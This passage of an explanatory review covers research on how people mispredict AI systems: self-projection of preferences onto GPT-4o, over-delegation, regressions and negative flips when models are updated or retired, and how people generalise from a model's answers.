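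Participants also didn't know which model they were predicting, which matters because models of that period disagreed with each other. When asked to divide 100 tokens, GPT-4o-mini gave 31, Gemini 1.5 Pro gave 89 and Gemini 1.5 Flash gave nothing. A participant might therefore sensibly aim for the middle. Replacing GPT-4o's answer with the average of all four models' answers gives estimates of r from 0.09 to 0.49. These are higher than before in most problems but still below one half in all of them, so not knowing the model explains only part of the error.

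The two estimates also suggest that people base their predictions partly on the average human choice. If they guessed somewhere between their own choice and the AI's true choice, r and ρ would add up to 1. He and colleagues found sums well below 1, and in the model the remaining weight falls on the average human choice. For gifts from 100 tokens, the average prediction puts a weight of 0.35 on the participant's own gift, 0.20 on GPT-4o's and 0.45 on the average person's. Individual predictions vary a great deal around this pattern, and people's own choices account for only 8% to 25% of the variation.

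### Is the slope real?

The simple slopes are probably too low. A person's answer to a single question is partly random, and randomness in her own choices flattens the fitted line. He and colleagues corrected for this in the gambling and giving problems with *instrumental variables*. In effect, they used only the part of each choice that they could predict from the same person's answers to similar questions. The slopes for these six problems rose from 0.35–0.49 to 0.41–0.55. The highest figure, for doubled gifts, is the least reliable because only it failed a statistical test of whether the similar questions were suitable for this correction.

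Participants might also have remembered their own answers and repeated them as predictions. To check this, He and colleagues included a tenth problem, a gift from 200 tokens, which participants predicted but had never faced themselves. Participants predicted that the AI would give 0.85 more tokens from 200 for each extra token they had given from 100. Their gambling choices were much less closely related to this prediction, which suggests that people project their generosity in particular. The check doesn't rule out every use of memory, because someone who remembered giving 30 tokens from 100 could have doubled that number.

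People make a similar mistake about each other. In September 2025, He and colleagues asked 300 new participants to predict the average choices of other participants instead of an AI's. The slopes were between 0.22 and 0.59, and on average the slope for the AI was 87% of the slope for people. But the new participants' average predictions were much more accurate. They gave 20 tokens out of 100 and predicted 24, so they were off by 4, whereas the first group was off by 17 about GPT-4o. The comparison is rough because the second group was older and less generous, but it suggests that a donor would also project her own tastes onto a human assistant, though she would predict that assistant's choices more accurately.

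Experience with AI made no clear difference. The slope was 0.06 lower for people who used generative AI at least two days a week, which could easily be chance, and 0.08 higher for people who had ever used a chatbot such as ChatGPT. Frequent users were no better at predicting GPT-4o's choices. A modest benefit is still possible, since the slope for frequent users could be as much as 0.16 lower, compared with a typical slope of about 0.4. People also chose for themselves whether to use AI, so the comparison can't show how practice would change a person's beliefs.

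### From false beliefs to losses

He and colleagues measured participants' beliefs. The experiment involved no delegation and did not measure welfare, so the step from those beliefs to over-delegation depends on their theoretical model. They recorded one best guess for each question and did not ask how sure the participant was. Someone with little idea of what a chatbot will do may reasonably base her guess on what she would do herself, but her uncertainty may stop her from delegating.

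GPT-4o also had no room to reason, because the prompt demanded a bare number and He and colleagues calculated the AI's choice from the probabilities of the first token, the first small piece of text in its answer. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) also restricts models to a single token, to find their default preferences when instructions leave a choice open. It argues that a model can reason well and still have no stable preferences. An assistant that reasons before it acts might choose differently from GPT-4o in this experiment, and much more capable models have since superseded GPT-4o, so the estimates of r are historical.

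He and colleagues expect self-projection to last longer. The formula for r contains the AI's choice, so a new model can change r even if nobody's beliefs change, but the slope depends only on what people choose and what they predict. If people with different tastes predict the same AI's answer, and each person's prediction leans towards her own choice, the slope will be positive whatever the AI does.

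This argument shows that a new model can't remove self-projection by itself, but people might still learn to stop projecting. The argument also needs adjusting if the assistant adapts to its user. A generous user should then expect more generous choices, and only expecting more generosity than the adaptation justifies counts as self-projection. He and colleagues think this excess is still likely, because earlier research found that people project their current tastes onto their future selves.

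### Other experiments on beliefs and delegation

The following experiments test parts of the argument, but none repeats this design with a newer model, so they provide no new estimates of r or ρ.

Some evidence conflicts with the idea that people expect an AI to behave like a person. *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (Barak and Costa-Gomes, 2025) reports an experiment from April 2024 in which 72 students played the guessing game in groups of three. They guessed 29 on average against two other people and 23 against GPT-3.5 and Claude 2. The guesses against the AIs were lower mostly because more students chose zero, the answer that perfectly logical players would reach. Those who chose zero often cited the AI's reasoning ability, but both models actually guessed 50.

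These students overrated the AI's logic, while the participants in the 2025 experiment underrated it, predicting a guess of 49 when GPT-4o's was 24. Unlike those participants, Barak and Costa-Gomes's students came mainly from quantitative subjects and played against the AI. The students' mistake was also harmless, because any guess below 50 beats two opponents who both guess 50. Even a student who chose zero would have won the prize.

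People may also want an AI to behave differently from a person, whatever they predict it will do. Niszczota and Antoniou (2026), in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, asked 1,153 people in Britain to rate ways of dividing £10 with a stranger. Half rated divisions made by a person, and half rated divisions made by a language model on a person's behalf. Participants earned a bonus for matching the most common rating, which gave them a reason to report what they thought others would approve of. They rated the language model's offers as less appropriate, although the most common response didn't change. The study measured views about what an AI should do, so it doesn't test whether people can predict its choices. But it suggests that someone might make a decision herself even if she expects the AI to choose well.

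Ellis and Huang come closer to measuring beliefs about a current model, because their participants estimated how many of 13 lottery choices each Claude Opus 4.5 agent would predict correctly. Participants who picked the agent given their written instructions thought it was better, but on average it was worse for them than the agent given their earlier choices. Those who picked the agent given their earlier choices were right on average that it was better, but greatly overestimated the difference. The main results were similar with GPT-5.4 in place of Claude.

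The two models did differ when they were given both a person's instructions and her earlier choices, and these pointed to different lotteries. Claude followed the instructions 67% of the time and GPT-5.4 only 49%. A user who had learned how one model treats her instructions could therefore misjudge the other, even if she gave both the same information.

Personalised agents can also err in directions their owners don't foresee. On new questions about home energy, the GPT-5 agents in *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents* never chose the neutral option, though the people they represented sometimes did. One question was about charging electric cars more slowly when little renewable power was available. Whenever an agent and its owner took opposite sides on it, the agent was in favour and the owner was against.

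The study had only 12 participants, and their views were not a fixed standard, because some preferred the agent's answer to their own and changed their minds after reading it. If a user's preferences move towards the AI's choice, her belief that the AI represents her becomes more accurate, but it is unclear whether to judge her welfare by her old preferences or her new ones.

Even people who have an AI that shares their values may not want it to act for them. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, gave 121 people a questionnaire about their values and used the answers to build three AI advisors for each person. One advisor recommended the option that the person's values favoured, one argued from those values but recommended the opposite option, and one both argued from those values and recommended the option they favoured. When participants then considered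 using the advisors for new tasks, they rejected all three in 12% of cases if they would only consult the advisor, but in 38% of cases if it would act on their behalf.

The tasks were hypothetical, so the results don't measure real delegation. But the delegation model assumes that users have no separate dislike of letting the AI act. If real users do have one, they will over-delegate less than the estimates of r and ρ imply.

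Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) studied real delegation. In December 2025, 69 of the company's employees let Claude agents buy and sell their belongings in an office market without asking for approval. The market ran in four parallel versions. In two of them, each employee had an even chance of getting Claude Opus 4.5 or the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. For the same item, Opus earned $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. The median price was $12.

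The employees didn't seem to notice that Haiku got them worse deals. On a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated Opus's deals at 4.05 and Haiku's at 4.06. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the results of the Opus market and 11 those of the Haiku market, a split that could easily arise by chance. Anthropic carried out only the deals from a market where everybody had Opus, so Haiku's worse deals cost nobody any money. The employees also couldn't choose which trades to delegate, so the experiment didn't measure over-delegation. They saw the results of all four markets before ranking them, but many still couldn't tell which agent had served them better.

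## A more accurate model that makes new errors

An update that improves an AI only on average can hurt even a user who has learned exactly where the AI is reliable, because her knowledge can become outdated.

Suppose a doctor uses an AI that predicts, with 95% accuracy, which patients will be back in hospital within 30 days of going home. She uses the predictions to decide whom to enrol in an expensive support programme. After a year, she has learned to trust the AI on elderly patients. The developer then releases a version that is 98% accurate but makes mistakes on elderly patients, and she still trusts its predictions for them. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) uses this example to argue that developers pay too little attention to what users already know about a system.

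Suppose she sees 1,000 patients and decides about the younger ones herself. Suppose also that the old AI made no errors on elderly patients and the new one makes errors only on them. The AI's errors fall from 50 to 20, but the number she acts on rises from 0 to 20.

### The box-sorting game

Bansal and colleagues tested the idea by having people play an online game for money. In each round, the player saw a box, and an AI named Marvin recommended labelling it "defective" or "not defective". The player could accept the recommendation or press "compute", which always produced the right label but earned nothing. Players earned 4 cents for accepting a right recommendation and lost 16 for accepting a wrong one.

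The correct labels were random, so nobody could become good at judging boxes. But Marvin's errors followed a pattern. For example, Marvin might be wrong about every blue square. The player saw the result of each round, so she could discover the pattern.

Marvin started out 80% accurate, so accepting every recommendation would earn 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 16 = 0 cents on average, the same as always pressing "compute". A player could make money only by learning when to trust Marvin.

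The game lasted 150 rounds. At round 75, Marvin's accuracy rose to 85% for three groups of players. In one group, it kept making errors on the same kind of box, but less often. In another, its errors were limited to a narrower set of boxes, such as small blue squares instead of blue squares of any size, so it made no new errors. In the last group, it started making errors on boxes it had previously got right.

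Players in the last group did worse than they would have with no update, even though Marvin had become more accurate. Players whose update introduced no new errors did better. Bansal and colleagues attribute the loss to players having to relearn when to trust Marvin. Performance dropped after the update and then stabilized.

The following table uses payoffs to show how large the effect can be. A player sorts 100 boxes, 20 of them blue squares. She has learned that the old Marvin gets the blue squares wrong, so she presses "compute" for those and accepts its recommendations for the other 80.

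| Marvin's errors in 100 boxes | Earnings before she notices any change | Earnings once she has learned the new pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Old version: 20, all blue squares | – | $3.20 |
| Update with no new errors: 15, all blue squares | $3.20 | $3.40 |
| Update with a new pattern: 15, all of another recognisable kind | $0.20 | $3.40 |
| Update with no pattern: 15, scattered at random | $0.80 | $1.00 |

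With the new pattern, she accepts 65 right recommendations and 15 wrong ones, so she earns 65 × 4 − 15 × 16 = 20 cents. In the earlier accounting, this is a direct effect, because she delegates the same boxes as before. If she learns the new pattern, her earnings rise to $3.40, the same as with the compatible update.

The last row was not part of the original experiment. If the errors have no pattern, the best she can do is accept everything, which earns her 85 × 4 − 15 × 16 = 100 cents. That is $2.20 less than she earns with the old version, however well she understands the new one. With scattered errors, Marvin would have to be 96% accurate for her to earn as much as she did with the 80% accurate version, whose errors she could recognise.

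### Measuring new errors and training against them

A *compatible update* is one that is still right wherever the old version was right. To measure how close an update comes to this, Bansal and colleagues use a *compatibility score*:

C = (cases that both versions get right) / (cases that the old version gets right)

The compatible update in the table scores 80/80 = 1. The update with a new pattern scores 65/80 = 0.81, and the one with scattered errors scores 68/80 = 0.85. The score doesn't measure how hard the new errors are to learn. It also weights every case equally, whether or not the user relies on the AI for it. The doctor's new AI scores 930/950 = 0.98, yet all 20 of its errors affect her decisions. Bansal and colleagues therefore also define *local* compatibility, which counts only the cases where a particular user trusts the AI.

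They then measured the score for classifiers, programs that sort cases into categories. They trained an old version on 200 examples and a new one on 5,000, using either logistic regression (a simple statistical method) or a neural network. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one.

| Prediction | Method | Old AUC | New AUC | Compatibility score |
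|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will a convict reoffend? | Logistic regression | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| | Neural network | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.53 |
| Will a borrower fail to repay? | Logistic regression | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.66 |
| | Neural network | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| Will a patient die in hospital? | Logistic regression | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.40 |
| | Neural network | 0.71 | 0.84 | 0.76 |

The lowest score, 0.40, means that the new classifier was wrong on 60% of the cases the old one had got right. This update may not have improved accuracy at all. At that score, the new classifier can be right more often than the old one only if the old one was right on fewer than 62.5% of cases. AUC can rise even if accuracy doesn't, because it measures only how well a classifier ranks cases. The jump from 200 to 5,000 examples is also much larger than in a typical update, so these scores show that new errors can be common,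 but they don't show how common they usually are.

Ordinary training has no reason to avoid new errors. It minimises a loss, L, which is larger the less probability the classifier gives to the right answer, and the old version doesn't enter into it. Bansal and colleagues add a penalty, D, which they call *dissonance*:

L_c = L + λ·D, where D = L if the old version was right on that case, and D = 0 otherwise

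The number λ (lambda) sets the strength of the penalty. If λ is 2, a mistake counts three times as much on a case the old version got right as on one it got wrong. For example, if the new classifier gives the right answer a probability of one half, its loss is 0.69 on a case the old version got wrong and 2.08 on a case the old version got right.

Raising λ makes the new version more compatible but can make it less accurate. In all three applications, the first gains in compatibility reduce accuracy only slightly, and later gains reduce it more. Bansal and colleagues also tried training the new classifier to imitate the old one's probabilities. This worked less well because the old classifier was less accurate and its probabilities were less reliable.

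A developer with many users may be unable to track what each one trusts the AI to do. Martinez, Gal and colleagues (2020), in *Personalization in Human-AI Teams*, instead fit the update to one user at a time. Their example is a doctor who specialises in moles on the face. An update raises her AI's accuracy from 70% to 90% overall but lowers it to 60% on facial moles. She may follow the worse advice without noticing the drop, or she may notice it and stop trusting the AI altogether, losing the benefit of the update elsewhere.

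Their method gives extra weight in training to cases from the user's own history, or only to the ones the old version got right. They try eight ways of setting the weights and keep whichever works best for that user on data held back from training. Compared with a version of Bansal and colleagues' method, this improved the trade-off between compatibility and accuracy by around 20% on average.

Individual results varied widely around the average. In one dataset of students answering practice questions, personalisation improved the AI's predictions by over 300% for one student but made them slightly worse for three of the ten. Martinez and colleagues measured only predictions, not anyone's decisions, so the figures don't show how much a user would gain.

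### Negative flips in language models

A *negative flip* is a case that the old version gets right and the new version gets wrong. Negative flips can make up a large share of cases even when accuracy hardly changes. *MUSCLE* (Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues, 2024) compared language models from 2023 with their successors after training each for the same task. On a multiple-choice test of language understanding, replacing Llama 1 with Llama 2 raised accuracy only from 72.7% to 72.9%, but 10.3% of answers went from right to wrong and 10.4% went from wrong to right.

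Echterhoff and colleagues reduce negative flips with a *compatibility adapter*, a small set of extra weights that they train on top of the new model. For each token in the training text, they pull the adapted model towards the new model if it predicts the token correctly, and towards the old model if it doesn't.

For the update from Llama 1 to Llama 2, this method cut negative flips on the same test by 41%, from 10.3% to 6.1% of answers. It also raised accuracy to 79.5%, perhaps because the adapted model combined knowledge from both versions. A more accurate model has fewer errors of every kind, so some of the drop in negative flips would have happened anyway. But total errors fell by only 24%, which suggests that the method specifically prevents new errors.

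More recent models also get worse on some questions as they improve on average. Language models can give different answers to the same question, so a single wrong answer may be bad luck. Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, therefore asked three OpenAI models 900 questions, 50 times each, in July and August 2026. They counted a question as reliably worse if the probability of a right answer fell by at least 20 percentage points and the drop was statistically significant.

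| Update | Type of question | Change in average accuracy (points) | Questions reliably better | Questions reliably worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | Knowledge | +2.3 | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| | Mathematics | +7.3 | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| | Following instructions | +1.9 | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | Knowledge | +1.4 | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| | Mathematics | −4.1 | 9.0% | 15.0% |
| | Following instructions | −3.9 | 6.7% | 13.3% |

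When Xu and Wu shuffled the answers between versions at random, the same procedure found almost no reliable changes, so these differences are real. But they chose tests that were neither too easy nor too hard for the models. On easier questions, which the models nearly always get right, there would probably be fewer changes in either direction.

Some negative flips matter only to certain users. The 3.9-point drop in instruction following shrank to 0.04 points when Xu and Wu ignored small formatting slips. A person reading the answer might not mind such a slip, but a program that expects an exact format could fail.

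How much a user loses can also depend on how she words her instructions. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab, 2026) compared models' ratings of how relevant documents were to search queries with people's ratings. With one set of instructions, moving from GPT-4o mini to GPT-5 mini turned 28.0% of all ratings from right to wrong, which was about half of the 56% to 60% that the older model had gotten right. With another set, which broke the task into a list of questions, the same update made the ratings more accurate.

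Smaller updates changed much less. Moving from Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash turned only 2.3% of ratings from right to wrong with the first set of instructions. Frequent small updates might therefore disrupt users less than rare large ones, although users would have to relearn more often.

It would help if users could tell which answers had become unreliable. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, looked for warning signs in six updates of small open models. In one case, the old model correctly named the blue whale as the loudest animal on Earth, but the new one named the howler monkey. Sheng and Lu tested the new model's confidence and several measures of how far the two models differed on the same question. Confidence was the best sign for multiple-choice questions, while differences between the models often helped more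 with difficult mathematics and programming. No sign was best for every task or update.

Some of the signs were also much less useful to someone who didn't know whether the old answer had been right. On one multiple-choice test, when Sheng and Lu considered only questions the old model had got right, the new model's confidence ranked a negative flip as riskier than another case 82% to 85% of the time. When they included all questions, this fell to between 59% and 63% (guessing would give 50%). Other signs were less affected. For one update, the same figure for a measure of how far the two models differed on programming problems fell only from 80% to 76%. But an ordinary user doesn't usually know which old answers were right, and measures of this kind need the models' internal probabilities, which closed models don't expose. She might still notice a pattern, such as a weak subject, but these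 results suggest that errors in language models are often harder to learn than "all blue squares".

### When the provider retires the old model

A user who knows that an update has made her task worse may want to keep the old version. With a hosted model, the provider decides how long she can. In *When the Model Retires*, Kim (2026) studied what happens to open-source software when OpenAI, Anthropic or Google shuts down a model it relies on. He searched for recorded code changes that moved a project away from a retired model and estimated that 82% of them came after the shutdown date.

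A late change doesn't always mean the software had broken. Only 40% of the late changes in a hand-checked sample were repairs to software in use, and some projects may have stopped using the model earlier. But some failures went unnoticed because the software hid them. One program for identifying dog breeds labeled every dog a golden retriever.

Few developers seem to have checked for new errors. In 93% of the changes, they simply replaced the model's name, and only 4.5% of the descriptions mentioned a set of tests. Kim's method misses unrecorded tests, so the true share may be higher. Providers give developers little help. According to *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), they publish release notes but rarely disclose which behaviour has got worse, and they sometimes change a hosted model without changing how programs call it.

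Careful testing can make a forced replacement go well. In *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life*, Casey, Roberts and colleagues (2026) describe a customer-support system that handles 5.3 million chats a month and had to replace Claude 3 Haiku, a 2024 model. They compared ten alternatives, counting twice one model that they ran with and without reasoning. Seven gave clearly more correct answers on both main test sets. The instructions written for the old model also worked well with its successors, and attempts to improve them had mixed results.

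Casey and colleagues' comparison is evidence that many newer models are better for a given purpose, but it doesn't show that they make no new errors. The researchers compared average correctness, so an alternative could have passed despite doing worse than the old model on some kinds of question. They also had several models to choose from. One of the ten was clearly worse than the old model on the company's own questions, and they had already rejected two others that couldn't reliably produce the required format.

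### Do users relearn fast enough?

The loss can be temporary. Players in the box game did recover, and in the worked example, a player who learns the new pattern earns $3.40 instead of $3.20. Whether she gains overall depends on how long she takes to learn it and how soon the next update arrives.

Before the update, she earned 3.2 cents a box. After it, she earns 0.2 cents a box until she learns the new pattern, and 3.4 cents from then on. She therefore loses 3 cents on each box before relearning and gains 0.2 cents on each box afterwards, so she needs 15 boxes after relearning to make up for each one before it. With 75 rounds left, she would have to learn the new pattern within about five rounds to gain from the update by the end of the game. On average, the first new error wouldn't appear until about the seventh round.

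If updates come at regular intervals and each has the same effect, she gains only if relearning takes less than a sixteenth of the interval. Yu and colleagues note that Google released four versions of Gemini Flash within three and a half months of 2026, or about one every five weeks, which would give her about two days to relearn. Casey and colleagues' company has to replace a model roughly every 12 months, which would give her about 23 days. The doctor in the first example would have to wait 30 days just to find out whether a single prediction was right.

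These figures depend on the game's high penalty for mistakes and on an update that introduces many new errors. In general, for each box before she relearns, she needs 5 × (share of boxes with new errors) / (gain in accuracy) boxes afterward. If an update introduces new errors on 2% of boxes and raises accuracy by 2 points, she needs only five boxes instead of 15, and her total loss is also much smaller. The objection is much stronger for an update like this.

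The calculation also assumes that a user starts relearning as soon as she sees an error, and there is some evidence that people don't. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) examines what people did after an AI gave advice that they had strong reason to think was wrong. On the next task, they changed their estimate in response to the AI 10.7% of the time, compared with 22.0% in other cases. But adjusting for differences between people, rounds and recommendations reduced this gap to less than one percentage point, which is too small to distinguish from chance.

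Ignoring one mistake can be reasonable, since even a good AI makes some, but it becomes harmful when the mistake is the first sign of a new pattern. People may also be slow to consider that an update has made things worse. Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Assessing Policy Updates*, had participants correct an AI agent that moved around a grid collecting coloured balls, and then judge whether the updated agent was better. Participants tended to assume that it was, although they were warned in the instructions that updates could do harm. They judged more accurately when they saw the two versions side by side in a situation where their scores differed most. Because the updates came from their own corrections, participants may have been more optimistic than they would be about a provider's update.

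Average recovery times can mislead too. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026), a study in which people reported their beliefs about an AI after each round of feedback, warns that very different patterns of behaviour can produce the same average. In the box game, some players may have relearned at once while others never did.

Kim found little sign that experience with earlier updates taught software developers to expect new errors. In 85 projects that had lost two or more models, 73% of the changes came after the shutdown date, both the first time and on later occasions. The developers did become faster at repairing the damage, as the typical late change came 45 days after the first shutdown but 22 days after later ones. With only 85 projects, Kim could have missed a moderate improvement in planning ahead.

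The objection therefore holds for errors that users can see and recognise, provided the new version stays in use long enough. It fails for scattered errors, because they have no pattern to learn and even a perfectly informed player earns $1.00 instead of $3.20.

### What compatibility costs

Compatible training has a drawback if it makes the new version less accurate. Suppose the developer of the box game can release either an 85% accurate version with a new pattern of errors or an 83% accurate version with no new errors. An experienced player would earn $3.20 per 100 boxes with the compatible version at first and $3.32 once she had learned which blue squares were now safe. With the more accurate version, she would earn $0.20 at first and $3.40 later.

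The compatible version is therefore better for her unless she sorts more than about 37 boxes after relearning for every box she sorts before she has relearned. A new player has no old habits to preserve and has to learn Marvin's errors with either version. Once she has, the compatible version will leave her 8 cents worse off per 100 boxes. The case for compatibility is weaker when many users are new or a version will stay in use for years.

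Bansal and colleagues' penalty protects only the old version's right answers, so it doesn't encourage the new version to repeat old mistakes. Echterhoff and colleagues also prefer the new model to make the same mistakes as the old one when it can't be right. They argue that users may have found ways of coping with familiar mistakes and would be unprepared for different ones.

That argument makes sense for a user who checks the answers she knows are unreliable, but it is much less convincing if she never noticed the mistakes, or if they harm someone else, such as a borrower whom the AI wrongly rates as unlikely to repay. Echterhoff and colleagues acknowledge that their method could pass on the old model's biases, but they didn't test for this.

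Training a new model to stay compatible with a weak one can also lower its accuracy for little benefit. Phi 1, a small model from 2023, solved only 3.4% of the problems on a school mathematics test, while its successor solved 30.0%. Compatible training reduced the successor's score to 27.0% and prevented only 2% of the negative flips, the problems that Phi 1 solved and its successor got wrong.

Keeping the old version available would spare experienced users the loss without making the new version less accurate, but users who have already switched can lose by going back. Yu and colleagues found that replacing Llama 3 with Llama 3.1 turned 6.7% of relevance ratings from right to wrong, while the reverse change did so for 21.8%. Sheng and Lu tried using both versions, sending the old model the 10% of questions most likely to have gone from right to wrong. In the three examples they discuss,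 this fixed some of the new errors but also lost some of the new model's improvements, and only one example showed a clear overall gain, of 1.8 percentage points.

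## A language model used on questions it cannot answer

Players in the box-sorting game saw only a few kinds of box, so they could learn which kinds Marvin got wrong. People can ask a language model about anything, so they can't test it on every question first. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) studies how people infer from a few answers where else the model will succeed, and then use it there.

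Vafa and colleagues call this inference the *human generalisation function*. It is a person's belief that a model will get one question right, given how it answered another. For example, someone who sees a model solve college physics problems may expect it to solve elementary maths problems too, but conclude nothing about its knowledge of Japanese literature.

An ordinary test scores every model on the same list of questions. When people choose the questions, the list depends on the model. Let h(x|f) be the share of question x among the questions people give to model f, and let t(x, f) be 1 if the model gets x right and 0 otherwise. Its accuracy in use is then

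sum over all questions x of h(x|f) × t(x, f)

With a compatible update, t never falls, but h can shift towards questions that the new model gets wrong.

Vafa and colleagues say that such a model *dominates* the old one. They prove that the dominant model can still be less accurate in use, and the proof needs only two questions, one that the dominant model gets wrong and one that the old model gets right. If people ask the dominant model only the first and the old model only the second, the dominant model scores 0% and the old one 100%. The proof puts no limits on how people choose questions, so it shows that a reversal is possible but not that it is likely.

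### Accuracy on chosen questions and welfare

Vafa and colleagues also give a more natural example. One model can do only arithmetic. A second can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, which students learn first. A user correctly works out the first model's limits, but after seeing the second do harder maths, she assumes it can do all maths.

Suppose she has 100 questions of each kind.

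| Kind of question | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Asks 100, 100 right | Asks 100, 100 right |
| Multivariable calculus | Asks none | Asks 100, 100 right |
| Single-variable calculus | Asks none | Asks 100, none right |
| Accuracy in use | 100% | 67% |

A one-third fall in accuracy in use doesn't by itself make her worse off. If she gains 1 from each right answer and loses L from each wrong one, the first model gives her 100 and the second 200 − 100L, so she is worse off with the second only if L is greater than 1. With L = 0.5, she gets 150 from the second model despite its lower accuracy, because it gives her 100 more right answers.

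The direct effect of the change is zero, since both models get all the arithmetic right. The delegation effect is 100 − 100L. If L is between 1 and 2, the second model leaves her worse off than the first but better off than no AI. If L is above 2, she would do better with no AI. A user who knew what the second model could do would get 200 regardless of L, so she loses 100L by over-delegating, even when she gains from the update.

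These thresholds apply if a question she doesn't delegate is worth nothing to her. If she can do calculus herself and gets 0.3 from each question after subtracting her effort, her total with the first model is 160, and the switch leaves her worse off whenever L is above 0.4.

High stakes make a mistake more harmful, but they should also make a user more careful. If a wrong answer loses her L times what a right answer gains her, she expects to gain from delegating a question only if she thinks the model's chance of answering correctly is above L/(1 + L). This threshold is 50% when L is 1, 90% when L is 9 and 99% when L is 99. A user with a lot to lose therefore comes to harm only if she is very confident in the model and mistaken about it.

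### What people infer from one answer

To measure how people generalise, Vafa and colleagues recruited participants through Prolific and paid them a flat $2.50 for 15 pairs of questions. For each pair, participants estimated how likely a language model was to get one question right, then saw how it had answered the other and could revise their estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks in two standard tests of language models and ranged from law and medicine to logic puzzles. The dataset contains 18,972 judgements.

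For most randomly chosen pairs, the second question made no difference to the estimate. Vafa and colleagues therefore used an algorithm to look for pairs that would change people's beliefs. They then trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to predict these changes. It ranked a pair that changed people's beliefs above one that didn't 81% of the time. A simple statistical model given only whether the earlier answer was right did so 60% of the time, so people's inferences also depend on what the two questions are about.

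A wrong answer was more likely than a right one to change a person's belief about how the model would do on another randomly chosen question (46% against 32%, as estimated with BERT). For example, a wrong answer to an easy question about colour would damage people's confidence in the model's chemistry, while a right answer would do little to raise it.

People's inferences were sometimes badly wrong. Llama 2, a model from 2023, correctly tracked which positions the players in a football match ended up in. This made participants more confident that it could solve an almost identical puzzle, but it got that puzzle wrong. It also correctly answered an economics question that required calculation, then failed at basic arithmetic.

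Such inferences would often be sound if a person had given the answers. Vafa and colleagues tested this with high-school chemistry questions and logic puzzles, telling participants that some answers came from people and some from AI, without saying which. When a person had given the answers, the more confident participants were that the next answer would be right, the more often it was. This link was less clear for language models. The human answers came from only 15 people, so this is weak evidence, but it suggests that people apply a rule to AI that works better for humans.

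### How GPT-4 compared with weaker models

Vafa and colleagues then compared eight models, all now obsolete, by how well BERT's simulated human beliefs matched the models' actual answers. If a model gets a question right, the score counts b, the simulated belief that it would. If the model gets the question wrong, the score counts L × (1 − b), so doubt about a wrong answer counts for more when mistakes do more harm. Dividing by the highest possible total puts every score between 0 and 1. The columns show how confident a user must be before she uses the model.

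| Model | 50% (L = 1) | 90% (L = 9) | 95% (L = 19) | 99% (L = 99) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.386 | 0.379 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.528 | 0.397 | 0.386 | 0.382 |
| Llama 2, 70 billion parameters | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.384 | 0.381 |
| Alpaca, 7 billion parameters | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.393 | 0.392 |

GPT-4 scores best of all eight models at the 50% threshold and worst at 99%. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence, and that more capable models can do worse on the questions people choose for them when mistakes have serious consequences.

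The data support this conclusion only weakly. The gap between GPT-4 and Alpaca at the 99% threshold is 0.013, estimated from 500 sampled pairs of questions, and could be due to chance. GPT-4 was the best model at 90%. On a second measure, which penalises confident mistakes more heavily, it was still the best at 95% and came last only at 99%.

At the 99% threshold, the score is almost entirely the average doubt about wrong answers, so it also doesn't measure accuracy on chosen questions. GPT-4's score of 0.379 means the simulated people gave its wrong answers, on average, a little over a 60% chance of being right, and they gave Alpaca's nearly the same chance. But a user who needs to be 99% sure wouldn't use an answer she thought was 60% likely to be right.

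Dividing by the highest possible total also hides that a better model makes fewer mistakes. Suppose one model gets 30 of 100 questions wrong and another gets 60 wrong, and people accept 62% of the first model's wrong answers and 61% of the second's. The first model would score slightly worse at very high stakes, even though people would accept about 19 wrong answers from it and 37 from the second.

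The simulation's design partly explains why the stronger model does worse at high stakes. The simulated beliefs depend on the two questions and on whether the earlier answer was right, but not on which model gave it. Because a better model gets the earlier question right more often, it tends to raise people's confidence in all its answers, including the wrong ones. Survey participants judged an unnamed system from a single answer and didn't delegate anything to it, whereas real users might know they were using GPT-4 and have some idea of its weaknesses. The study shows that people generalise in predictable ways and are sometimes wrong, but it doesn't show that GPT-4 left cautious users worse off than a weaker model would have.

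### Do people predict newer models better?

Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, propose that people make these mistaken inferences because they expect tasks that are hard for humans to be hard for AI. People therefore take a failure on a task that is easy for humans as strong evidence that the AI is bad in general, and a success on a hard task as strong evidence that it is good. Laboratory experiments in the paper confirmed that this distorts people's beliefs and can lead them to use AI when they shouldn't, or to avoid it when they should use it. People project human difficulty onto an AI much as they project their own preferences onto it.

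Participants in Vafa and colleagues' survey did not decide whether to delegate tasks. In *Dynamic AI Adoption under Anthropomorphic Beliefs*, Raux (2024) registered a plan for an experiment in which they would. Participants would see maths tasks whose difficulty for humans is known, choose whether to give each one to a person or an AI, and have a chance to learn how well the AI did. The underlying theory predicts that people will use AI too much for some tasks and too little for others.

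Another common error is to treat an AI's abilities as a single quantity. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people expected an AI agent that was good at one thing to be good at others, even after seeing evidence that it wasn't. They also overestimated AI agents relative to themselves. *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI* (2026), which reviews this and later work, notes an exception in that people who see an AI's weaknesses early on later underestimate it. It also reports that people tend to decide that a language model either can or can't do something, with nothing in between.

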